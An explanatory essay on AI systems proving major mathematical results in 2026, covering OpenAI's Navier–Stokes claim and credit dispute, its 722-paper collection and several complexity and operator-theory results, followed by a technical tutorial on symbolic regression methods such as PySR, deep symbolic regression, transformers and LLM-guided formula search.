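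OpenAI's staff contributed no steps of the proof, but they steered the search. They told some groups of agents to aim for A or B and others for C or D. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours by showing that an unforced Euler flow can blow up. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and used its coding tool Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI first told him that it had only given the model the problem statement, then corrected this during the same call.

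Buckmaster had reason to ask because he and Alpöge had been working privately on the same family of problems, with help from Claude and Codex. In August they proved that an Euler flow with a smooth force can blow up, extending a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pursued for years. OpenAI began its effort on September 1 after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It later realized that the rumor was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had not solved any Millennium problem.

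Buckmaster, who had put drafts into Codex, asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them, but he did not accuse the company of using them. OpenAI replied publicly that its researchers and agents had not seen the unpublished work, but that it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months had affected its system, even through training. The pair's main progress came in August, within those two months. The proofs also differ, since OpenAI's Euler result has no outside force. On this evidence the case for copying looks weak, though outsiders have only OpenAI's word about its training data.

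Knowing that somebody may have solved a problem helps rivals judge where a large search is likely to succeed. OpenAI says that the rumor started its whole effort, but that it chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of its own Euler result.

The two sides also disagreed about how to share credit. Buckmaster says that OpenAI offered either to publish a day after he and Alpöge released their Euler result or to let him write the paper presenting OpenAI's proof. He declined both offers. OpenAI has since recognized the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem.

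Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled." The institute's December 4 update still referred to "claims" that the problem was settled, and announced no award. The prize process decides who deserves credit as well as whether the proof is right, and in this case credit may be harder to decide. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the $1 million prize.

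### OpenAI's October collection

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Unlike the August announcement, this one included the number of problems attempted, so we can calculate that the model made some progress on about 9% of them.

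According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems with results. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed. For another 27% of the 372, it claims only special cases. Each result took about three hours of the computing behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, the total cost was about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem with a result.

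About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, by Xena's count. That code needs to be read before it is treated as strong evidence, since in about 38 of 290 cases it does not state the paper's main theorem. The paper on Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, is one of these. It claims a full proof, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard also considers impressive. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that it released the collection with some formalizations unfinished.

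When a paper has no Lean code, readers have only the prose to check. OpenAI withdrew three such papers within a day of release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The cause was a sign error, which can invalidate a proof if two large quantities that must cancel add instead once the sign is corrected. By October 10 OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 papers without Lean code is a low rate, but it includes only the errors that readers had found. OpenAI warned in its own notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

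Papers in the collection also rely on one another. One argues that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that this is true for solutions in whole numbers. The 62-page proof depends on two other new papers in the collection, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

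The strongest result in the collection is much better supported. It shows that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, the first time anyone had excluded a whole strip of possible zeros. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and an outsider has repeated the check. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved six weeks later, also implies the result. It did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so the three-hour estimate doesn't apply to it.

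The mathematicians' reactions show why novelty is hard to judge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another field. He found the trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned. They combined his existing ideas in a new way, and a lot of good mathematics by people also combines existing ideas. By its own account, the paper on the zeta function mainly makes two existing methods work together.

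Fair credit depends on citations, which a reader can check more easily than a proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study and rules for revising and citing the papers, and promises better citations in future releases. The human contribution is harder to judge, because OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs. Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, set a good example when he simplified one of the collection's proofs in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed," as Quanta Magazine reports.

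A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and wrote that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) rejects that complaint but shares some of the concern behind it. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results and expects benefits to come once people understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere.

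### Three more results from late 2026

The determinant of a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both add up n! products, each with one number from every row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Because of those signs, subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, though it generally changes the permanent. A program can therefore turn many of the entries into zeros and compute the determinant in about n³ steps. For a 20 × 20 table, that means some thousands of steps instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products.

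The statement VP ≠ VNP implies that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n. It is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but proving it would not settle P ≠ NP. It had been open since the late 1970s.

According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on November 23, 2026, both with Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in his post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The October collection had contained only a much weaker bound on the permanent. The order of release does not establish who had a proof first.

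The theorem on the permanent is about ordinary numbers, so a reader should check which numbers the formal statement allows. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, minus one equals one, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

**The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.** Quantum computers can answer some questions after reading exponentially less of their input than any classical computer needs. Shor's factoring method relies on an advantage of this kind for inputs with a special repeating structure. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that such structure is essential, and that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a classical computer needs at most polynomially more reads than a quantum one.

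If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits of degree at most 2T. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably from input to input, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. If this is true, a classical computer can read the most influential bit, fix its value, and repeat with the remaining bits. After a modest number of reads, the probability hardly depends on the unread bits, so the computer can estimate it.

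A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November 2026. *The Quantum Insider* reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the company's research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Few of the year's results have both a Lean certificate and a proof that human experts have gone through and understood, but Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that this one does.

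The invariant subspace problem concerns smaller spaces, such as lines, that a linear map keeps inside themselves. These are called invariant subspaces. A quarter turn of the plane sends the point (x, y) to (−y, x), which moves every line through the origin onto a different line. With complex numbers, it sends (1, −i) to (i, 1), which is i times (1, −i), so the line through the origin and that point stays in place. In any finite number of complex dimensions above one, every linear map has an invariant subspace like this.

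The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear map on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the closest infinite analogue of ordinary space, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. In infinitely many dimensions, a linear map may send no line into itself. The shift, which turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …), is an example. It still has invariant subspaces, such as the set of all sequences that begin with 0, which it sends into itself.

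On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a map with no nontrivial invariant subspace, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), a post on the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

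The paper contradicts a proof posted in 2023 by Per Enflo, a well-known mathematician who had earlier found such maps in a wider class of spaces. Enflo argued that the answer for Hilbert spaces is yes. Only the counterexample has passed a proof checker. In the three years after Enflo posted his argument, specialists had neither accepted it nor publicly rejected it. The new proof is also only five pages long, which makes it the easiest of the three for a person to check line by line.

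### Counting across mathematics

Lists of famous successes exaggerate how much AI can do because they leave out the failures. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests counting solutions to problems on lists drawn up beforehand, such as Hilbert's problems, the Millennium problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems, though it calls even this a crude measure.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 fell in the six months before the count in early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the best earlier year had four. Mentions measure fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty, so the figure does not mean that a third of all hard problems are now within reach. But a prominent problem is one that many capable people have already tried, which makes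 obscurity a poor explanation for why these had stayed open.

Proofs seem to make up about as large a share of models' results as of people's, although the counterexamples to the unit distance conjecture in May and the Jacobian conjecture in July made it natural to suspect that models mostly succeed by searching for strange examples. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had obtained over the past decade. In the October collection, Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%.

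A fixed list also shows which problems remain unsolved. AI companies have good reason to try famous problems, and OpenAI says that in September it set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem. The agents solved only Navier–Stokes.

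## Setting up a search for a formula

Unlike a search for a proof, which starts with a stated theorem, a search for a formula starts with data. The scientist has to choose the variables, the operations a formula may contain, how to measure its error and size, and the maximum size allowed. A poor choice can prevent the search from finding the right formula.

Kepler's third law is a good example because anyone can check it by hand. It relates a planet's distance from the Sun, a, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, T. The table covers the six planets Kepler knew, with distances in multiples of the Earth–Sun distance and periods in years. The last column comes from the straight line that best fits the data.

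| Planet | a | T | a^1.5 | 3.18a − 2.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.241 | −1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.07 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.95 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 | 2.62 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 11.868 | 14.32 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.447 | 29.452 | 28.10 |

The line accounts for 98.5% of the variation in T, which sounds impressive, but it gives Mercury a period of minus one year.

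### Variables, operators, size and error

A search can only use the variables in its data, and the data have to cover the cases the law describes. *From Kepler to Newton* (2021) used measurements of Mars alone to find a rule that looks like Kepler's third law. It is a different law, because it relates one planet's angular speed to its distance from the Sun at each moment, while the third law compares different planets.

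The choice of operators matters just as much. PySR's *API Reference* lists addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as the defaults. No formula built from these four equals a^1.5, so a search that uses them can only approximate Kepler's law. The user can add a power operator, or make T² the target, since T² = a³ needs only multiplication. Each added function enlarges the search, so adding all of them is not a solution. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials*, a 2023 cosmology paper, treats the operator set as a prior assumption about the answer and suggests comparing the results from several sets.

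The formula a^1.5 has a size of three nodes (the power, a and 1.5), and the straight line has a size of five. This measure counts all operations equally, but *SymbolNet* (2024) points out that a chip may need many more clock cycles to compute a tangent than a sine. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, argues that the simplest formula is the one its user can interpret most easily. A function that particle physicists use every day may be an odd choice in fluid dynamics. PySR, which Cranmer created, therefore lets the user set how much each symbol adds to a formula's complexity.

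The usual measure of error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the formula's predictions and the data. It suits measurements that are all equally uncertain. For the planets, it makes a 1% error in Saturn's period count about 15,000 times as much as a 1% error in Mercury's, so a different measure is better when percentage errors matter.

In PySR, a search for the planetary formula could look like this:

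```
from pysr import PySRRegressor

model = PySRRegressor(
    binary_operators=["+", "-", "*", "/", "^"],
    constraints={"^": (-1, 1)},
    maxsize=15,
)
model.fit(a, T)
print(model)
```

The `constraints` line limits every exponent to a single symbol, which rules out expressions such as a^(a^a). The size limit is 15 nodes here, half the default.

### How fast the possibilities multiply

Suppose a formula may contain a, constants, and the five operators in the code, with no limit on exponents. There are 20 possible trees with three nodes, including a^c, the skeleton of Kepler's law (its shape with the constants left blank). There are 400 trees with five nodes, 10,000 with seven, 280,000 with nine and 8.4 million with eleven. With 29 nodes, just under PySR's default limit, there are about 5 × 10²⁰.

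Some of these trees are duplicates, such as x(x + c) and x² + cx. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) generated every formula in one variable with up to ten nodes from a similar set of operators, and found 5.2 million valid trees but only 134,234 different formulas. Removing duplicates saves a lot of work. Even so, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) reports that searching everything up to ten nodes still takes about 200 processor-hours, and that even a far larger computer would add little more than one node. The longest formula in a standard set of physics problems has 40 nodes. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) puts the number of ways to fill in that one tree at about 1.4 × 10³².

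These numbers do not prove that the problem is hard, because a clever method might skip most of the formulas. The proof that it is NP-hard, by Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, starts from a number puzzle. For example, can copies of 6, 10 and 15 add up to 29? To turn this into symbolic regression, take a single data point with x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10, x₃ = 15 and y = 29, and allow only addition. A formula with zero error exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (There is none for 29, but for 31 the formula is x₁ + x₂ + x₃.)

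The puzzle is easy with three small numbers, but in general it is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A program that quickly found the best formula for every data set could therefore be used to solve all of those problems quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular search may still be easy. Kepler's law, for example, is among the first 20 trees. But a program that finishes in a reasonable time on long formulas can't guarantee that it has found the best one.

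### How PySR searches

PySR's version of genetic programming keeps 31 separate populations of 27 formulas each by default, starting with small random ones. In each population it repeats these steps:

1. It draws 15 formulas at random and compares their errors. The best one wins this tournament with a probability of 98.2%. If it doesn't win, the next best gets the same chance, and so on.
2. It copies the winner and changes the copy at random, for example by replacing an operator, adding a node or deleting a branch. About 2.6% of the time it swaps branches between two winners instead.
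3. It puts the new formula in place of the oldest one in the population.
4. After many such changes, it simplifies the formulas and adjusts their constants.
5. It copies some good formulas into other populations, and keeps a record of the most accurate formula of each size.

One of the populations of candidate formulas for the planetary data might contain a × c, which has a mean squared error of 4.4 even with the best constant, c = 2.84. A single mutation replaces × with the power operator. Refitting the constant then gives a^1.4999, and the error falls by a factor of more than a million.

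PySR replaces the oldest formula in a population, not the worst, to keep the population from settling too early on one kind of formula. It also simplifies formulas only occasionally. For example, x × x − x × x equals 0, but one mutation can turn it into x × x − x × y, and simplifying it to 0 immediately would prevent that mutation. In tournaments, PySR penalizes formulas whose size is already common, so the search keeps working on both short and long formulas.

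Cranmer tested six programs on nine laws that scientists originally found from data, with five one-hour runs for each law. PySR recovered Kepler's third law and six others in every run, but never Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines. The two methods based purely on neural networks recovered none of the nine. Cranmer judged the results by eye and knew PySR better than the other programs, so the comparison is not neutral. Still, de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues also report in *SRBench++* that genetic programming tended to do best on real-world data in an earlier benchmark. Anyone proposing a neural method has to show that it beats programs like PySR.

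Genetic programming also searches inefficiently. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, tested a simple version on problems small enough to list every formula. The algorithm kept returning to formulas equivalent to ones it had already tried, and was less likely to find the best formula than random draws from a list of the distinct ones. But random drawing requires making that list first, which is impractical for long formulas.

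Sometimes the search misses a short formula. Desmond, who helped develop the exhaustive method, describes a test on 100,000 noise-free points from the bell curve in which the exhaustive search found the exact formula with seven nodes. PySR and three other programs missed it, and Operon found it only in an 11-node form. Running the search several times from different random starting points reduces this risk but does not remove it.

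### When a good skeleton gets bad constants

A program has to fit a skeleton's constants before scoring it. Most programs use a method such as BFGS, which starts from a guess and repeatedly changes the constants in a direction that lowers the error. This method can stop at a local minimum far from the best solution.

Suppose the data follow y = sin(10x), with x spread evenly from 0 to 2π, and the search proposes the correct skeleton, sin(bx). If the fit starts at b = 1 and moves downhill, it stops near b = 1.09, where the mean squared error is about 0.98. A formula that always predicts 0 has an error of only 0.5, so the search would discard the correct skeleton in favor of that formula.

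Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, measured how often a search discards a good skeleton because its constants were fitted badly. They studied LLM-SR, a program in which a language model proposes skeletons, and used a better method to refit the skeletons it had discarded on 129 problems. On average, 22.16% of these then had a lower error than the formula the program was keeping at the time, even after they refitted that formula too. In the worst run, the figure was 65.75%.

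They also collected 200 promising skeletons and compared four fitting methods. A method failed on a skeleton if its error was more than three times the lowest of the four. BFGS failed on 70% with one starting point and on 54.5% with several. Their own method, SAGE-Fit, failed on 9.5%, but took a median of 0.57 seconds per skeleton instead of 0.16.

SAGE-Fit searches only for the constants that linear least squares cannot solve for directly. In a sin(bx + c) + d, those are b and c, because once they are fixed, least squares gives the best a and d. SAGE-Fit generates 100 starting points for the search and keeps the eight whose predictions differ most. It compares predictions because points with very different constants can give the same function, as with sin(x) and sin(x + 2π), and starting from both would waste time.

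The failure rates are slightly biased in SAGE-Fit's favor because it helped set the standard for success. A discarded skeleton can also be wrong even if better fitting lowers its error. The more convincing test changed only the fitting method inside PySR and kept the limit of 30 minutes per problem. The number of correct skeletons rose from about 5 to 15 out of 129. Most of the problems remained unsolved, so bad constants are only part of the difficulty.

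### Reading the Pareto front

PySR returns a list of formulas of different sizes. The Pareto front consists of those for which no other is both simpler and more accurate. For the six planets, it begins like this:

| Nodes | Formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 73.5 |
| 3 | a^1.4999 | 0.0000032 |
| 5 | 0.99898 a^1.50037 | 0.0000009 |

The straight line has five nodes and an error of 1.7. It isn't on the front because the three-node formula is shorter and much more accurate.

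A common way to read the front is to look for a steep drop in error followed by small gains. Here, going from one node to three divides the error by about 23 million, and going from three to five divides it by only 3.6. PySR's score is the fall in the logarithm of the error per added node, which is 8.5 for the first step and 0.64 for the second. However, by default PySR considers only formulas with an error at most 1.5 times the lowest on the list, so on these data it would skip Kepler's law and return a longer formula. The whole list is therefore worth reading.

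The three-node formula, with the exponent rounded to 1.5, is the one to keep. The five-node formula fits Jupiter and Saturn better, which dominate the squared error, but fits each of the four inner planets worse. Its value for the length of Earth's year is off by nine hours, even though that length is exactly 1 in the chosen units.

However, a^1.5 overestimates Jupiter's period by about two days because it omits the planet's mass. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) gives the full law as T = √(4π²a³/(G(M + m))), where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass and m is the planet's. Jupiter has about 1/1047 of the Sun's mass, which shortens its period by 0.05%, from 11.868 years to 11.862. The five-node formula imitates this effect by adjusting constants that have nothing to do with mass. The right fix is to add mass as a variable and search again.

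Cornelio and colleagues did include the masses when they searched data on pairs of stars orbiting each other. One result, √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)), is almost exactly the correct law. Another was much longer and had less than half the error, so choosing by error alone would have given the wrong formula.

Desmond objects that the usual ways of choosing from the front are arbitrary, since a different definition of size can change which formulas are on it. He recommends minimum description length, which measures size and error in the same unit, information. It adds up the information needed to write down the formula, its constants and its errors on the data, and picks the formula with the lowest total. A longer formula is chosen only if it reduces the information needed for the errors by more than its extra symbols and constants add. The calculation requires an estimate of the measurement uncertainty,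 which a scientist should have anyway.

### Units as a filter

A formula that adds a distance to a time cannot be a physical law, however well it fits the data. The two sides of an equation must also have the same units. Kepler's law can be written as T = a^1.5, with a time on the left and a power of a distance on the right, only because measuring T in years and a in Earth–Sun distances makes the omitted constant equal to 1.

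With the right variables, matching units can determine most of a formula. Suppose a planet's orbital period T depends only on its orbit's semi-major axis a, the gravitational constant G and the star's mass M, and has the form T = k·aˣ·Gʸ·Mᶻ, where k is a plain number. The units of G are m³/(kg·s²). The seconds match only if −2y = 1, so y = −1/2. The kilograms require z = y, so z = −1/2, and the meters require x + 3y = 0, so x = 3/2. The formula must therefore be T = k√(a³/(GM)), and data from a single planet give k as about 6.28, or 2π. Matching units can't determine the effect of the planet's own mass m, because m/M has no units, so multiplying the formula by any function of m/M would leave its units unchanged.

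*Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), which used the program AI Feynman to recover the elliptical orbit of Mars from Kepler's tables, suggests that units probably also guided Kepler. Some programs reject every formula with inconsistent units. PySR instead adds a penalty of 1,000 to the formula's error by default, and it lets constants have any units. The straight line therefore avoids the penalty, because 3.18 can be in years per unit of distance and 2.23 in years. For a stricter test, the user can allow only constants without units and supply G and M as variables. The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the data. If the periods are in seconds, the squared error of the straight line is more than 10¹⁵, and an extra 1,000 makes no difference.

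## Neural networks that search for formulas

Genetic programming changes formulas at random and starts again from small random formulas for every new data set. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict which formulas are worth trying, either from the network's own attempts on one data set or from millions of example formulas. They have also combined networks with evolutionary search. Many recent systems use a general-purpose language model instead of a network trained for this task. In most of these systems, the network proposes skeletons, which are formulas with the constants left blank, and an ordinary numerical routine fits the constants.

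### A network trained on one data set

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, trained a new network for each data set. The network writes a formula one symbol at a time, following its expression tree from the top down. At each step it gives a probability to every permitted symbol, and the program draws one. The product of the drawn symbols' probabilities is p(τ), the probability of the whole formula τ.

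Adjacent symbols in the string can be far apart in the tree. In the string − × sin × x x cos x 1, which represents sin(x²)·cos x − 1, the final 1 comes right after an x but is an operand of the minus sign at the top of the tree. So the network's input at each step is the new symbol's parent and sibling in the tree, not the previous symbol. The program blocks pointless choices by setting their probabilities to zero. For example, it never puts exp directly inside log, because log(exp(x)) is just x. It also forbids any trigonometric function inside another, which excludes a few legitimate formulas.

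When a formula is complete, a routine such as BFGS fits its constants and the program computes a reward:

R(τ) = 1/(1 + NRMSE),

where NRMSE is the square root of the mean squared error, divided by the standard deviation of the measured values. A perfect formula earns 1, and a formula that always predicts the average earns 1/2.

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the average reward, E[R(τ)]. This is the wrong target here, because the user keeps only the best formula and throws the rest away. Suppose every formula from network A earns 0.8, while 95% of the formulas from network B earn 0.5 and the other 5% earn 1. The averages are 0.8 and 0.525, so the usual objective prefers A, although only B finds the answer. Petersen and colleagues instead maximize the average reward of the best fraction ε of the formulas:

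J(θ; ε) = E[R(τ) | R(τ) ≥ R_ε(θ)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and R_ε(θ) is the reward that only a fraction ε of its formulas reach. In each training step, the program draws N formulas and changes the weights in the direction

(1/(εN)) Σ (R(τᵢ) − R_ε) ∇ log p(τᵢ),

where the sum covers only the formulas that reach the threshold. The term ∇ log p(τᵢ) is the direction that makes formula τᵢ more likely, so the formulas furthest above the threshold have the most influence. If ε is 5% and N is 1,000, the other 950 formulas have no effect. Petersen and colleagues call this a risk-seeking policy gradient.

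In tests on twelve standard formulas, with 100 runs for each and two million candidate formulas per run, the network trained with the risk-seeking objective recovered the exact formula in 83.6% of runs. The same network trained on the average reward recovered it in 46.7%, a simple genetic programming system in 60.1%, and Eureqa, a commercial evolutionary program, in 73.9%. The difference between the two objectives was clearest for √x, where training on the average produced a higher average reward but found the formula in only 5% of runs, compared with 96% for risk-seeking training.

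The lead over Eureqa varied by formula. The two were almost equal on sin(x²)·cos x − 1 (72% and 73%), and Eureqa did much better on log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) (85% against 35%). No program ever found x⁴ − x³ + y²/2 − y. Petersen and colleagues chose the settings for their own method and for genetic programming using two of the twelve test formulas.

The method has two basic weaknesses. The network never receives the data as input and learns about them only through the rewards. It also transfers nothing from one data set to the next, so it must be trained again for every problem.

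### Transformers trained on millions of formulas

A computer can generate unlimited practice problems for symbolic regression by making up formulas, picking input points and calculating the outputs. In *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales*, Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on such examples. The network takes the points as input and outputs a skeleton, which is a formula with a placeholder for each constant. Training took three days on a single graphics card and used about 225 million formulas, built from 10 million skeletons. For a new data set, the network proposes 32 skeletons. The program then fits the constants in each one from four starting points, using an optimization method called BFGS, and keeps the formula with the smallest error.

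The long computation now happens only once, during training. On 52 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, the transformer matched the best accuracy of a simple genetic programming library more than a thousand times faster. However, the skeletons of all 52 were among the 10 million used in training, though with different constants and input ranges, so the network never had to produce an unfamiliar skeleton. Biggio and colleagues also tested it on 200 skeletons kept out of training, where it still beat the other programs at most time limits. The transformer can handle at most three variables, and if its first proposals are all wrong, it can't learn from them and can only draw more.

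Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers*, trained a larger network to output the constants too, for formulas with up to ten variables. The network represents each number as a sign, four digits and a power of ten, so 2.4242 becomes +, 2424, E−3. BFGS then starts from these values, which makes it less likely to stop at a poor local minimum. For data from sin(10x)·e^(0.1y), the network output sin(9.9x)·e^(0.1y), and BFGS corrected the 9.9 to 10. When BFGS started from random constants, it ended at −sin(0.095x)·e^(0.27y).

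On 10,000 synthetic test formulas, 29% of the answers were accurate to within 0.1%, ignoring the worst 5% of points, when BFGS started from the constants the network predicted. The figure was 19% when BFGS started from random constants and 17% for a network trained to write only skeletons. The predicted constants help less when the data are noisy, because the noise distorts them too.

On SRBench, a public benchmark that includes 119 of the Feynman formulas, the two most accurate programs, Operon and SBP-GP, both use genetic programming. The transformer from Kamienny and colleagues ranked fourth in accuracy. It was much faster than those two and returned shorter formulas, but it did worse on 14 data sets that follow a system over time, because their points look unlike the random clusters it was trained on.

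A transformer chooses each symbol by what was likely in its training formulas, and nothing tests the fit until the formula is finished. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression*, added Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero and many provers also use. Given an unfinished formula s, the program picks the next symbol a with the largest value of

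Q(s, a) + β P(a | s) √(ln N(s) / (1 + N(s′))).

P(a | s) is the transformer's probability for the symbol a, s′ is the formula with that symbol added, N counts visits, and β sets how much to explore. To evaluate a new partial formula, the transformer completes it, BFGS fits the constants, and the program computes a reward for accuracy plus a bonus for brevity. Q(s, a) is the best reward that any completion has received, rather than the average, for the same reason that Petersen and colleagues train on the best samples.

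R² is the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for. With a small bonus for short formulas, planning raised the share of Feynman problems with an R² above 0.99 from 84.8% to 94.9%, and from 35.7% to 78.5% on the data sets that follow a system over time. This threshold isn't very demanding, since even the straight line through Kepler's planets came close to it. The formulas for the Feynman problems also averaged 57 nodes, while mv²/2 needs only seven, so many of them are probably good approximations rather than the laws themselves. Without the bonus, they averaged 84 nodes and made worse predictions far outside the training range.

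### Simplifying the problem with a network

Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark's AI Feynman instead fits an ordinary neural network to the data and then looks for simplifying properties in the fitted function. The tests for these properties compare points that are rarely all in the data, but a program can evaluate the network at any point.

Suppose that adding the same amount to x₁ and x₂ never changes the output. Then the formula depends only on x₁ − x₂, and one variable can replace two. Or suppose that

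f(x, y) · f(x₀, y₀) = f(x, y₀) · f(x₀, y)

for many values of x and y, with f(x₀, y₀) not zero. Then f is a function of x times a function of y, and the program can search for each factor separately. This saves a huge amount of work. A product of two five-node factors has eleven nodes, and in the search for Kepler's law there were 21,000 times as many trees of that size as trees with five nodes. The program applies such tests repeatedly, until the remaining pieces are easy enough for a conventional search.

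Physical laws often have these properties, but many other formulas don't. Biggio and colleagues left AI Feynman out of their comparison because it still needs another search program when a formula cannot be separated or contains arbitrary constants. A fitted network is also only an approximation, so noise in the data can hide a real symmetry or suggest a false one.

Other hybrids combine a network with evolution directly. Petersen and colleagues suggested running several generations of genetic programming inside each training step, so that evolution improves the network's formulas before the network learns from them. Several of them later helped to build uDSR, which combines a network, genetic programming and other methods. Adding these methods can help a lot. *RISR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for 129 problems from LLM-SRBench, a benchmark designed so that a program cannot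 succeed by remembering famous laws. A formula passes if at least 95% of its predictions are within 1% of the true values. Deep symbolic regression solved none of the problems, while uDSR solved 29.5%, the same share as PySR.

### Language models that write formulas as programs

A general-purpose language model is trained on a lot of physics text, so it can suggest some formulas for a "damped oscillator" before it sees any numbers. LLM-SR uses this knowledge in repeated rounds of three steps, described in *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). First, the model gets a description of the problem, the meaning of each variable and some of the better formulas found so far, and writes a new formula as a Python function with adjustable constants. A numerical routine then fits the constants and calculates the error. Finally, the program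 stores the formula in one of several populations, from which it draws examples for later prompts, favoring those with low error. The method is still evolutionary, but a language model replaces the random mutations. LaSR adds a library of concepts, in which the model describes in words what successful formulas have in common, to guide the rest of the search.

LLM-SR gives the model only one number about each formula, its overall error. Several systems from 2026 provide more information. In Liu and colleagues' system, the model writes and runs code to analyze the data before proposing a formula. In Kepler's planetary data, for example, plotting the logarithm of the period against the logarithm of the distance from the Sun gives a straight line with a slope of 3/2, which suggests a power law.

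With DeepSeek-V3.1, this lowered the average error on 17 disguised physics formulas from 0.230 to 0.067. The error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the data, so always predicting the average gives an error of 1. On three biology problems, the error rose from 0.060 to 0.094. The whole test had only 33 problems, too few to conclude much about particular subjects.

Li and colleagues provide the error at every data point, which can show where a formula goes wrong. A separate network converts these errors into input for the language model, and another suggests corrections to the best formula. Their system solved 63.6% of the 129 problems, and they also measured what each part contributed, using a single run:

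| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 7.8% |
| With pointwise errors and learned edits | 36.4% |
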